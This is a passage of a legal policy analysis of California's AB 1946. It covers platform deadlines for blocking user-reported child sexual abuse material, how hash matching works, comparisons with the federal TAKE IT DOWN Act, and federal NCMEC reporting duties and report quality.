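The government had argued that the images could help abusers groom children, normalize abuse, sustain the market for real images and make real victims harder to identify. These were essentially the arguments that had failed in 2002. As the opinion on LAW.co notes, the Supreme Court had left room for the government to show a stronger link between virtual images and abuse, but the government offered no new evidence of one. The judges' own review of the research was inconclusive. A 2021 Sentencing Commission study found that 43.9% of possession offenders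 had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offense. That figure describes people already convicted over child pornography and can't show that images caused the conduct. An earlier report by the same commission found that most research did not support a causal link when other risk factors were absent.

The ruling covers only possession at home, and the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain. Two of the three judges added that the Supreme Court should give more guidance in a suitable case.

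Commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, have taken up that call. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that AI-generated CSAM at scale warrants at least reconsidering the reasoning in *Free Speech Coalition*. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wrote on 10 November that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. By early December, no rehearing or Supreme Court petition appears to have been reported. The usual 90-day deadline for seeking Supreme Court review was 23 November, but the Court can extend it.

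*Anderegg* changes little for California's platforms. The Seventh Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in California, and the right it recognized covers only possession at home. Nobody has a constitutional right to distribute obscene images, so the state can require a platform to block an obscene AI-generated image that a user has posted, even if that user could lawfully keep it at home in Wisconsin.

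AB 1946's definition is most open to constitutional challenge where it covers photorealistic images of invented children that show sexually explicit conduct but are not obscene. *Free Speech Coalition* suggests that the First Amendment protects these images. There may be few of them, but a reviewer with 48 hours to act can't have a jury decide whether an image is obscene by community standards. A platform would be sensible to remove such an image under its own rules, as the First Amendment allows. The constitutional question would then arise only if a platform left one up and the state tried to penalize the platform.

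## What a platform must do with a user's report

From January 2027, a platform that receives a user's report of CSAM has 48 hours to block the image, 72 hours to tell the user in writing what it has done, and seven days to give a final answer. AB 1394 allowed 30 days for both the block and the final answer. The procedure is in section 3273.66 of the Civil Code, which AB 1946 largely rewrote.

### Making the report

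The reporting mechanism must be reasonably accessible, "clear and conspicuous" and free of dark patterns. AB 1946 takes its definition of "clear and conspicuous" from California's law on automatically renewing subscriptions. That definition is mostly about appearance, and requires text to be larger than the text around it or to stand out through its font, color or surrounding marks. The definition of a dark pattern comes from the state's privacy law and covers an interface whose design substantially impairs people's ability to choose for themselves.

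Neither definition limits how many taps it can take to file a report. A link in bold red type could be conspicuous on its page even if that page is five menus deep. But a path so long that people give up is a fairly good example of a dark pattern, so a platform that makes its link hard to reach would be taking a risk.

Hard-to-find reporting tools seem to have been common under AB 1394. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2026), a group at the University of San Diego School of Law that sponsored AB 1946, tested the phone apps of Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok. Reporting took five to seven clicks or more, some menus used vague labels such as "nudes", and no platform clearly told users about their rights under California law. The institute supports the bill, but anyone with a phone can easily check its click counts.

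In the same letter to the Senate, the institute claimed that 99% of people who tried to report sexual exploitation to Meta never got through. Its evidence doesn't support that. The figure comes from a court filing in which people suing social media companies said that 1% of users who had "bad experiences on Instagram" finished submitting feedback. Many of the others may never have started a report, and their bad experiences may not have involved CSAM.

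Any user who lives in California can report an image, whether or not they appear in it. The person in the image and the person who posted it can live anywhere. It is less clear whether someone without an account counts as a "user", because the enacted text, as published by GovBuddy, doesn't define the word. Technology trade groups read an earlier version as letting non-users report, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed this among the groups' concerns. A mother who finds her son's picture on an app she doesn't use may have to open an account to be sure of her rights.

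The report must contain enough information for the platform to find the image, such as the name of the account that posted it. The platform can't insist on any particular item, so it can't reject a report for lacking a link if the account name and date are enough to locate the post.

The platform must also collect contact details and write to the user by a method the user chooses, such as text message or email. AB 1394, in the version reproduced by FindLaw (2026), required a method outside the company's control, so Meta could not have answered a Facebook report through Messenger. AB 1946 drops that condition, so a platform can now offer replies inside its own app, as long as it doesn't use dark patterns to steer users toward them. In-app replies are convenient for most users, but a teenager whose ex-boyfriend knows her password would be safer getting replies outside the app.

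### When a person must look

A person must review a report if there is no "established or known hash match" to CSAM and the platform has not otherwise blocked the image. AB 1946 sets no qualifications for reviewers, and they can work for an outside contractor.

A platform can avoid human review by automatically blocking everything users report. This would cost little and quickly remove real abuse images from view, but it would also let people take down lawful posts by reporting them. Section 3273.66 gives the person who posted an image no right to notice or an appeal, so anyone whose lawful post was blocked would depend on whatever appeals process the platform chose to offer.

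The human review has no deadline of its own, but a platform that leaves reports in a queue may miss the deadline for blocking. The duty to block applies when there "is" a reasonable basis to believe that the image is CSAM, even if no reviewer has formed that belief yet. If a reviewer opens a report on the fourth day and finds an obvious abuse image, the platform is already two days late in blocking it. The platform misses no deadline by reviewing a lawful image that late.

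### How hash matching works

Hash matching compares short codes, called hashes, with a list of hashes for known CSAM, so a company doesn't need to hold the original images. Nobody can simply turn a hash back into the picture.

**An exact hash** depends on every bit of the file. The widely used SHA-256 method calculates a 64-character code from the file's data, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one pixel gives a completely different one. Two different files almost never share a code, so a match is close to proof that the files are identical. But ordinary handling can change a file's hash. For example, if an app compresses a photo when somebody sends it, the copy looks the same to a person but has a different exact hash.

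**A perceptual hash** depends on what the picture looks like. One simple method works as follows:

1. The program shrinks the picture to a grid of gray squares, nine across and eight down.
2. In each row, it compares every square with the one to its right and writes 1 if the left square is brighter, or 0 if it is not.
3. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows produce a code of 64 digits.

A compressed copy has nearly the same pattern of light and dark as the original, so its code may differ in only two or three digits. Codes for unrelated pictures differ on average in about 32 of their 64 digits. The program counts the differences and reports a match if the number is below a chosen limit. A higher limit finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. PhotoDNA, the best-known system of this kind for CSAM, uses a more elaborate calculation.

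AB 1946 defines a hash as a "unique, fixed-length alphanumeric value", which fits exact hashes better than perceptual ones, because perceptual hashing gives similar pictures similar codes and sometimes the same code. No fixed-length code can be strictly unique, since there are more possible files than codes. A court would very likely accept both kinds of hash, given how widely companies use perceptual hashing to detect child sexual abuse material. A platform with only a near match would be wise to block the image or have someone look at it.

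Neither kind can recognize an image that nobody has identified before. When a student uses AI to make a fake nude of a classmate, the picture is new, and the ordinary photo it was made from was never on a list of CSAM. The reported image therefore has no match, and a person must review it unless the platform blocks it first. Once a reviewer confirms that the image is CSAM, the company can store its hash and recognize later copies, but a second fake of the same classmate would usually need its own review.

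Many reports of AI-generated images will probably follow this route. AB 1946's human review rule therefore matters more for new fakes than for photographs that have circulated for years, which are more likely to be on a list.

### Platforms must disclose whether they matched

Platforms don't have to run reports through hash matching. The Senate removed that blanket requirement from AB 1946 in August, after its Judiciary Committee noted that a state order to search images might raise a Fourth Amendment problem. The failed 2025 bill had a similar requirement, according to CalMatters' *AB 1137*. GovBuddy's summary of the enacted bill still incorrectly describes hash matching as part of the review.

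The enacted text instead requires the platform to tell the user, in its written confirmation, whether it has put the report through hash matching. The platform must also say whether a person has reviewed the report, or that nobody has because the image is already blocked.

A platform that never uses hash matching must therefore tell each person who reports an image that it doesn't. This puts fairly weak pressure on platforms, because the answers go to individual users and no agency collects them. The answers could still be useful in a lawsuit. A platform that wants the lowest cap on damages also has to act on hashes from NCMEC anyway.

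### Blocking the image and its copies

The platform must permanently block the reported image within 48 hours of receiving the report if three conditions hold:

- there is a reasonable basis to believe that the image is CSAM;
- the platform displays, stores or hosts it;
- the report contains enough information to locate it.

Section 3273.66 has no exception for weekends. If a user reports an image at 21:00 on a Friday, the platform must block it by 21:00 on Sunday.

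AB 1946 probably requires platforms to block reported images in unencrypted direct messages, even though it defines "block" as removing material from being "publicly viewable". Users can report images they receive in these messages, but a platform might argue that it has nothing to block because the images were never public. That argument is weak because the duty itself is to block the image from being "viewable on the social media platform", without the word "publicly". Accepting reports about private messages would also serve little purpose if the platform could then leave the images there.

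The platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove and block other instances of the same material. AB 1394 had the same rule. *California Law Requires Platforms To Take More Action Against Child Sexual Exploitation*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, called this a "notice-and-staydown" requirement, meaning that the platform must try to keep the material from coming back. That reading is reasonable because blocking the copies already online would do little good if anyone could post the image again.

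Hash matching is the obvious way to find copies, because nobody can search millions of posts by eye. A large platform that doesn't use it on incoming reports will probably need it for this duty. The statute has no test for how much a copy can differ and still be the "same" material. A smaller version of the picture surely counts, but a heavily edited one is harder to classify.

### What the platform must tell the user

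Within 72 hours, the platform must send a written confirmation of the actions it has taken, including the disclosures about hash matching and human review. AB 1394 required the platform only to acknowledge receiving the report, but it had to do so within 36 hours and then give an update every seven days.

Users will learn more from the first message, but they may wait three days for it, twice as long as before. That is a long time for a 14-year-old who has just found a fake nude of herself online. Platforms can easily send an automatic receipt immediately, and a platform that wants the lowest cap on damages must still acknowledge the report within 36 hours.

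Within seven days, the platform must send a final written determination. It must give one of three answers:

- the image was CSAM on the platform, and the platform has blocked it;
- the image is not CSAM;
- the image is not displayed, stored or hosted on the platform.

The platform doesn't have to give reasons, and the user has no right to appeal. None of the three answers fits a platform that has blocked an image without deciding what it shows. A platform that blocks an image automatically may avoid a human review, but it still has to reach a conclusion about the image within a week.

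If circumstances beyond its reasonable control prevent the platform from meeting the deadlines, it has 10 days from the date of the report, down from 60 under AB 1394. An outage at a company that hosts the platform's data would probably qualify, but having too few reviewers would not, since the platform decides how many to hire. The platform must notify the user within 48 hours of learning that a delay is likely.

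### A report made on 1 March 2027

Suppose a student in Fresno reports an image at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, and nobody has reported it before.

| Step | Limit under AB 1394 | Limit under AB 1946 | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | 36 hours | None | None |
| Block the image | 30 days | 48 hours | 9:00, Wednesday 3 March |
| Confirm in writing what the platform has done | None | 72 hours | 9:00, Thursday 4 March |
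| Send progress updates | Every seven days | None | None |
| Send the final determination | 30 days | Seven days | 9:00, Monday 8 March |
| Finish everything after a delay beyond the platform's control | 60 days | 10 days | End of Thursday 11 March |

The exact hour is less certain for the last two deadlines than for the others. California normally counts days by excluding the first and including all of the last, so the platform could argue that it has until the end of 8 March to send the final determination, though finishing by 9:00 would be safer. The 10-day limit runs from the "date" of the report, which suggests that it is counted in whole days.

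Suppose the platform learns at 15:00 on Tuesday 2 March that an outage will make it miss its deadlines. It must tell the student by 15:00 on Thursday 4 March and complete all the steps by the end of 11 March. The extension also covers blocking, so the image could stay online for more than a week after the original deadline.

### Wording that does not fit together

Several parts of section 3273.66 no longer match because legislators changed the deadlines but left some of the old wording in place. The marked-up text on CalMatters shows that, until August, the bill had a single 48-hour deadline for nearly every step, including the final determination, and a five-day limit for delays. Legislators replaced the single deadline with separate ones and doubled the limit for delays to 10 days.

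**The delay clause still starts at 48 hours.** It applies if the platform "cannot comply" with all the steps within 48 hours, even though the confirmation isn't due for 72 hours and the final determination isn't due for seven days. In the Fresno example, an outage that prevented any work until Wednesday afternoon would move the deadline for the final determination from 8 March to 11 March, even if the platform could easily have met the original date. An outage that began on Sunday 7 March would not extend the deadline, because nothing had stopped the platform from finishing in the first 48 hours.

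A court could reasonably read the clause as referring to whichever deadline the outage affects, but platforms shouldn't count on this. They can most easily avoid the problem by finishing early.

**The confirmation must tell the user the schedule for updates that are no longer required.** The law still refers to "regular written updates" required by subdivision (f), but that subdivision has dropped the weekly updates and now requires only the final determination. The best a platform can do is give the date by which it will send that determination.

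**The deadlines for replying to a user can pass before that user reports.** The platform's 72-hour and seven-day reply deadlines run from when the material was "first reported". Under AB 1394 this rarely mattered, since only a person in the image could report it. Now hundreds of people might report the same post. If a second student reports the Fresno image on 10 March, both deadlines will already have passed. The sensible reading is that the deadlines for each user start with that user's own report. The 48-hour blocking deadline avoids this problem because it runs from when the platform receives a report.

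The rule on disclosing human review cites the wrong provision, subparagraph (B) of subdivision (b)(2). That subparagraph contained the human review requirement before the August amendments, but now contains only the condition that the image is not otherwise blocked. The meaning is still clear, so the error should do no harm.

### How the federal removal process compares

Many people who can report an image in California can also ask for its removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images. California shortened its own blocking deadline partly to match the Act's 48-hour limit, but the two laws cover different people and images.

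| | California, from January 2027 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any user who lives in California | The person in the image, or somebody with authority to act for them |
| Which images | CSAM, including obscene images of invented children | Intimate images of identifiable people of any age, real or forged, that somebody published without their consent |
| Time to remove | 48 hours from the report | As soon as possible, and within 48 hours of a valid request |
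| Copies | Reasonable efforts against other instances of the same material | Reasonable efforts against known identical copies |
| Required reply | Confirmation within 72 hours, final answer within seven days | None |
| Who can enforce it against a platform | Public lawyers, and people shown in the images | The Federal Trade Commission |

A federal request must be in writing with a physical or electronic signature, identify the image, and include a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. California requires neither a signature nor any statement about consent.

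A 16-year-old in California who finds a realistic fake nude of herself can use both laws, and her parents can make the federal request for her. A classmate who finds the fake can use only California's mechanism, unless she authorizes him to act for her. A 30-year-old victim of the same kind of fake can use only the federal process, because the image is not CSAM. If an obscene AI-generated image shows a child who does not exist, only California's rules apply, because no identifiable person can make the federal request.

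The Act also applies to more kinds of services. It covers sites and apps that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and the Federal Trade Commission's business guidance includes messaging and gaming services among them. The Act exempts email and broadband providers but not nonprofits, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. A service that falls outside California's rules because a charity runs it, or because its users can't keep a list of contacts, may therefore still have to act on a request under the federal Act.

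The Act doesn't expressly exempt encrypted messages either, but it may not help much with them, because a company can't easily find and remove an image it can't view.

The federal process is also better for people without an account. The FTC expects platforms to make the process easy for them, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. In the same guidance, the FTC encourages platforms to use hashing to stop removed images from spreading, and to share hashes with outside services where appropriate.

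One of those services is NCMEC's Take It Down service, which is separate from the Act despite its name. It covers images of people who were under 18 at the time, including those who are now adults. The service computes a hash on the person's device, so the image never leaves it, and NCMEC passes the hash to participating companies. This is useful when a teenager has the picture but doesn't know where others have posted it, because both legal processes require her to point to a particular post.

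### Federal enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026 and opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them. The FTC (2026) also reported that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written the week before to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Discord and Reddit, to remind them of the deadline. Ferguson told them they should give every request an identifying number, according to the Wiley briefing. The Act doesn't require such a number, but without one a victim may struggle to show when the 48 hours began.

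The agency then sent letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which offer to turn photographs of clothed people into nude ones, warning that they appeared to be breaking the law. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported that the letters threatened civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September, the agency published a consumer alert, FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to the complaint site if a platform has done nothing after 48 hours.

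No FTC lawsuit or fine under the removal rules appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so this doesn't show that the agency is unwilling to act. But a victim whose complaint leads to no action can't sue the platform under the Act.

Other federal agencies have taken stronger action, though not over removal requests. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security seized two web domains for distributing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. It also reports the first conviction under the Act's criminal provisions, of a man who pleaded guilty in April to publishing digital forgeries. NCOSE is an advocacy group that campaigned for the law. Both cases concern people who publish images, so they are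 little evidence of how quickly ordinary platforms respond to victims.

The best evidence on that point is an early audit of Facebook, which covers only how easy the process was to find. About two weeks after the deadline, the Children's Advocacy Institute looked for the "clear and conspicuous" notice of the removal process that the Act requires. The menu on a post had nine options on a computer and seven on a phone, and none mentioned nonconsensual intimate images or deepfakes. A search for "deepfake" in the Help Center returned results about counterfeit goods and spam. Meta had a page on intimate image abuse with a reporting link, but it was on a separate website and mentioned neither the Act nor the 48-hour limit.

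The auditors did not report sending Meta a removal request, so their audit doesn't show whether Meta removes images on time. Meta may also have changed its menus since June. If it hasn't, the same menu design would be a problem in California from January, because AB 1946 requires the reporting mechanism itself to be clear and conspicuous.

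## How user reports lead to federal reports to NCMEC

A platform's duty to tell NCMEC about an image that a user has reported comes from federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, not from AB 1946. The duty applies once the company knows what the image is. A user's report can lead to that knowledge because California's rules will often make someone at the platform look at the image. In the enacted text of AB 1946 on CalMatters, NCMEC's CyberTipline appears only in a clause that reduces a platform's potential damages if it reports to NCMEC and meets several other conditions.

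### What section 2258A requires

Under the current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report when it has "actual knowledge" of facts or circumstances that point to an apparent violation of certain federal laws. Those laws cover the sex trafficking of minors, the enticement of a minor into illegal sexual activity, and child pornography offenses, including production, distribution and possession. A provider may, but need not, report a child pornography offense that seems to be planned or imminent.

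Providers include email, messaging and cloud storage companies as well as social networks. Section 2258A has no exemption for small businesses or nonprofits.

The section does not define **actual knowledge**. In ordinary legal usage, it means the company in fact knew, not just that it should have known. An unread complaint is probably not enough, since it shows only what a user believes. Once a reviewer opens the image and sees a child in sexually explicit conduct, the company would find it very hard to deny knowledge. The violation only has to be "apparent", so the reviewer doesn't need to prove the child's age or identify the child. Deliberately leaving complaints unread would be risky, because courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

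**The deadline** is "as soon as reasonably possible" after the provider obtains that knowledge. The section gives no number of hours or days.

**The report itself** can be very thin. The provider must give its own contact details and report the facts or circumstances it knows about. Everything that would help police find somebody is at the provider's "sole discretion":

- the suspect's email address, IP address (which identifies an internet connection) or other identifying details;
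- when and how the user uploaded the material, or how the provider discovered it;
- the location of the person or website involved;
- the image, and the complete message that contained it.

Coffren (2025), testifying for NCMEC, told the Senate that federal law does not require platforms to submit "timely, substantive, consistent information". A company can therefore comply by sending a report that police can't use. The law also doesn't require platforms to remove the material after reporting it, though a company that knowingly kept distributing CSAM would risk prosecution under other laws.

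The provider must keep what it sent for a year after submitting the report, along with any reasonably accessible files that may give context about the reported material or person. It must store them securely and limit which employees can open them. Keeping these files partly makes up for reports that lack detail, because police can use legal process to request account records that the company left out.

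Fines apply only if a provider "knowingly and willfully" fails to report, so a careless or late report is much harder to punish than a deliberate refusal. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly active users, the maximum is $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for each later one. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000.

Section 2258A also states that it does not require providers to monitor users, read their messages, or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offenses. Many companies scan voluntarily. Companies that don't scan depend heavily on complaints to learn about CSAM, so California's reporting mechanism could make the most difference for them.

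### What Congress changed in 2024 and 2025

Congress added the duty to report trafficking and enticement in May 2024 through the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), usually called the REPORT Act. Until then, section 2258A required reports only about child pornography. The Act also raised the maximum fines, which had been $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones. It extended the preservation period from 90 days to a year. Providers may now keep material for longer to help combat child exploitation, and they must follow a federal cybersecurity framework when storing it.

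The Act also protects people who were shown in CSAM as minors and report it to the CyberTipline themselves. They generally cannot be sued or prosecuted over the report, even if it includes a copy of the image. The protection also covers certain representatives, including the parent of a child under 18, but has exceptions for misconduct and negligence.

The list of representatives does not include a classmate who finds the image, and the protection does not mention copies sent to a social media platform. A California user who reports somebody else's image should therefore give the platform the account name or a link, and should not save or forward the image.

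In December 2025, Congress further amended the law to require NCMEC to give police "all supplemental data included in the report" along with the report. The amendment doesn't add to what companies must send. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, which tracks amendments through Public Law 119-99, lists no later change.

A pending bill, the *STOP CSAM Act of 2026*, could put more pressure on companies by letting victims sue those that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host CSAM (*The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption*, 2026). Grassley and Durbin (2026) proposed it as an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. The House version lacks the amendment, and the two chambers had not published a final text by 5 December.

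### From the company to the police

A company's report goes first to NCMEC, which has no power to arrest or charge anyone. NCMEC's systems compare the attached files with images its staff have already labeled, so analysts can concentrate on new ones. The analysts label each new file with the type of content and the child's estimated age, and mark urgent cases. NCMEC then tries to work out where the offense happened.

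NCMEC usually sends reports from the United States to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, networks of police agencies. Congress reauthorized the task forces' funding through fiscal year 2028, according to RAINN's *PROTECT Our Children Reauthorization Act of 2025*. NCMEC sends reports from other countries to police there, directly or through Interpol. If a report doesn't show where the offense happened, NCMEC can't identify which local police should investigate, but it can still make the report available to federal agencies.

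The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies sent more than 99% of the reports, and five of them sent over three-quarters. Members of the public sent about 170,000, including more than 5,700 from victims. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

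About 9% of the reports concerned uploads in the United States, 77% involved users abroad, and the origin of the rest was unknown. US police still received about two million reports. Shehan (2026), also testifying for NCMEC, described the CyberTipline as the largest source of leads on child sexual exploitation for police in the United States and abroad.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for the share of reports that police can act on. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company gave enough information for police, and "informational" if it gave too little or if the image is viral and many people have already reported it. For 2025, it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. Together, these exceed the total number of reports by about two million, and NCMEC doesn't explain why, so we can't turn them into percentages. NCMEC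 also found that more than 10% of companies' reports didn't contain enough information to show where the offense occurred.

The figures for individual companies are worse but hard to interpret. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarized a letter in which NCMEC assessed eight large companies. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and judged more than 80% of those unusable. They may be more likely to give feedback on bad reports, so the unusable share of all Snapchat reports could be much lower.

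The Washington Times (2026) reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of the information needed to open an investigation. The article doesn't make clear whether those percentages cover all of Meta's reports or only those about trafficking and enticement. Meta (2026) told the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that it was "disappointed" by how NCMEC had described its reporting.

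NCMEC also notifies companies about images on their services. In 2025, it sent more than 172,000 notices, and removal took 2.6 days on average. Section 2258A sets no deadline for the platform, but a California user's report triggers a 48-hour one. A victim may therefore still benefit from having a California resident report an image to the platform, even if NCMEC is already tracking it.

### One user report in both systems

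Suppose the student in Fresno reports an image at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. Somebody has used AI to alter a picture so that a 15-year-old classmate appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The image has no hash match, and the platform hasn't blocked it. A reviewer opens it at 10:00 on Tuesday and recognizes it as child sexual abuse material.

| When | What California requires | What federal law requires |
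|---|---|---|
| 9:00, Monday 1 March: the student reports the image | The deadlines start running | Probably nothing yet |
| 10:00, Tuesday 2 March: the reviewer sees it | Block it by 9:00 on Wednesday | Report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible |
| 14:00, Tuesday 2 March: the platform reports to NCMEC | No separate step | Preserve the report and related files until 2 March 2028 |
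| 9:00, Thursday 4 March | Have told the student in writing what it has done | No reply to the student |
| 9:00, Monday 8 March | Have sent the student a final determination | No reply to the student |

A platform that reports to NCMEC within an hour but never writes to the student violates California's law but not federal law. Blocking the image and answering her on time satisfies section 3273.66, but the platform still violates federal law if it knowingly and willfully sends no report to NCMEC.

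Which police agency gets the case then depends on what the platform chose to include in its report. If the report gives the uploader's IP address and that address leads to Fresno, NCMEC can send the case to the task force for the area. Without an address or other clue to the location, the report might stall at a federal agency that has no obvious place to start, even though the student and her classmate both know which school is involved. AB 1946 does not require the platform to ask the student for details like the school's name or to pass them on.

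The timing of the federal duty is less clear if the platform automatically blocks the image at 9:01 on Monday. California then no longer requires a person to look at it, so the platform might argue that it has no actual knowledge. But it must still tell the student by 8 March whether it has determined that the image is CSAM. If it says yes about an image like this one, it can hardly deny to federal prosecutors that it had actual knowledge.

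### Images and messages that only one law covers

California's definition of CSAM covers more kinds of images on covered platforms than the federal reporting duty does. However, the federal duty also covers crimes committed without any image and services outside California's rules.

| What the company finds | Must it block the material after a California user's report? | Must it report to NCMEC? |
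|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a real child in sexually explicit conduct | Yes | Yes |
| A realistic fake showing only the nudity of an identifiable minor | Yes | Generally not for the image alone |
| An obscene drawing of an invented child | Yes | No |
| Messages enticing a child, with no image | No | Yes |
| Child pornography in a private cloud storage folder | Usually not, because storage services are mostly outside the rules | Yes |

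The most important mismatch between blocking and reporting involves fake nudes of classmates. A reviewer who finds nudity but no sexually explicit conduct must have the image blocked, but section 2258A usually doesn't require a report. If the pose might be lascivious, the judgment is difficult, and many companies will probably report the image to be safe. The surrounding messages can also matter. If an adult used threats to get a nude picture from a 14-year-old, the chat may show enticement even though the picture alone would not be reportable.

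NCMEC's "exploitative" category includes nude or sexually suggestive images of identified child victims that may not meet the federal threshold for CSAM. NCMEC can notify the company hosting these images, but that doesn't create a federal duty for platforms to report every nude fake they learn about.

The federal reporting duty doesn't cover obscene drawings, because section 2258A doesn't list section 1466A, the obscenity statute that AB 1946 added to California's definition. A company may still have to report a photorealistic image of an invented child if it shows sexually explicit conduct, because such an image can count as child pornography. The company doesn't need to predict whether prosecutors will charge obscenity instead, as they did with Steven Anderegg after Meta's report.

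AB 1946's deadlines apply only to reports of CSAM, so they don't cover enticement without an image, such as a 13-year-old's complaint about sexual messages from an adult. California doesn't require the platform to answer the child, but if a reviewer reads the messages and recognizes an apparent crime, the company must report it to NCMEC. A platform that sends such complaints to a slower queue could leave them waiting behind less urgent CSAM reports.

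The two laws also apply to different companies. The Internet Archive, an online library, is outside AB 1946 because it is a tax-exempt charity, but it submitted 820 CyberTipline reports in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee. The cloud storage company Box, whose files are also mostly outside California's rules, submitted 1,131.

The federal duty to report can also remain after a post is deleted. Suppose the uploader removes an image after a reviewer has seen it but before the platform answers the user who reported it. If no copy remains, the platform can truthfully tell that user that it no longer displays, stores or hosts the image. It must still report the apparent federal offense, because that duty depends on what the company knows, not on whether the image is still there.

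### Blocking an image while keeping the evidence

A platform can meet both California's duty to block an image and the federal duty to preserve it. Blocking only stops users from viewing the image, so the platform can keep a restricted copy for police. The duty to look for other copies also covers only those viewable on the platform.

Section 2258A's one-year preservation period begins when the company completes its report. If an automated system deletes a post and its account records on Monday and a reviewer prepares the CyberTipline report on Wednesday, the most useful evidence may be gone before the preservation duty starts. A platform can avoid this by designing its software to hide a post without deleting it and to save the relevant records at the same time.

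Blocking may also alert the uploader that somebody has complained. AB 1946 has no exception for cases where police ask the platform to leave an image up for a few days while they identify a suspect. The extension for circumstances beyond a platform's reasonable control probably wouldn't cover an informal request, since the platform could refuse. A court order would give the platform a better argument for the extension. Police would usually do better to obtain the preserved copy and account records, because the uploader can't destroy those by deleting the account.

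### What the platform can tell the user

The student learns from the final determination whether the platform found CSAM, but not whether police are investigating. After the platform files a report, Section 2258A allows it to disclose information from the report only to law enforcement or NCMEC, or as needed to respond to legal process.

This may conflict with AB 1946, which requires written confirmation of the "actions taken" on the user's report. Reporting the image to NCMEC could count as one of those actions. The conflict is probably small, because the fact that a company reported to NCMEC is not obviously information contained in the NCMEC report. But the federal text doesn't settle the point, and a cautious company might not mention NCMEC in its confirmation.

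The platform can safely give the student one of California's three prescribed answers without naming the uploader or attaching the image, because those answers describe the platform's decision about material she has already reported. It should not tell her whose account or IP address it sent to NCMEC, even if she asks.

The student is unlikely to learn much from NCMEC or the police either. Section 2258A limits NCMEC to sharing the report with police, certain providers and parties using legal process. Police may disclose it only for listed purposes, such as prosecuting a case. If she hears nothing for six months, she can't tell whether detectives are working on the case or nobody has opened it. She can contact the police herself with the account name and anything she knows about who made the picture.

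### Could this produce more low-quality reports?

AB 1946 will probably increase the number of CyberTipline reports, but the evidence is mixed on whether it will lower their quality. NCMEC's main figures for 2025 don't show how many company reports began with a user's complaint, so the first year of AB 1394 gives no usable baseline.

Platforms have good reason to over-report, because they can face a large federal fine for failing to report a known offense but none for sending a useless report. California's 48-hour deadline applies to blocking, not to CyberTipline reports, but a company may build one process that blocks every image users report and sends it to NCMEC. Opening the reporting mechanism to all users will bring in more mistaken complaints, and probably some malicious ones, which that process would forward to NCMEC.

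Platforms could send NCMEC irrelevant reports. TikTok submitted more than 3.6 million reports in 2025, and NCMEC told the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that the company routinely sent content unrelated to child exploitation. The Washington Times reported that the material included adults and clothed children. Staff at NCMEC or a police agency must sort through such reports, which leaves them less time to help children in danger.

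The REPORT Act is a closer comparison because it also expanded a reporting duty. Enticement reports rose by 158% in 2025 and trafficking reports by 323%, which NCMEC links partly to the Act. NCMEC found quality or consistency problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports in those categories, and police could not pursue many of them. But NCMEC also believes the higher trafficking numbers give a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had under-reported.

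California's system may also produce better reports. A user points to a particular post, usually from a particular account, which gives the platform information that an automated scan of anonymous files may lack. AB 1946 then requires a person to review an image that has no hash match and hasn't already been blocked, and that reviewer can remove obvious mistakes before they reach NCMEC.

An automated reporting process can fail badly when nobody checks its output. In 2025, Amazon AI Services sent about 1.1 million reports after searching AI training data for CSAM, and police could act on none of them. Amazon staff later reviewed the reports and found that 99.6% were false positives, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. Training data differs greatly from posts that worried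 users have flagged, so a social network should not expect an error rate nearly that high.

Human review can also help police. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that under the Fourth Amendment, police need a warrant to examine reported material beyond the scope of the company's own search. It cited *United States v. Wilson*, a 2021 decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. Officers may therefore need a warrant to open a file that no employee viewed. If a reviewer has already seen the image and this is noted in the report, officers may be able to begin investigating sooner.

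The number of new reports should be manageable nationally, though California's police may notice the increase more. If AB 1946 led to 100,000 additional reports a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be less than 0.5% of the 2025 total but about 5% of the reports NCMEC traced to the United States. If most uploaders were in California, a few task forces would receive much of the increase.

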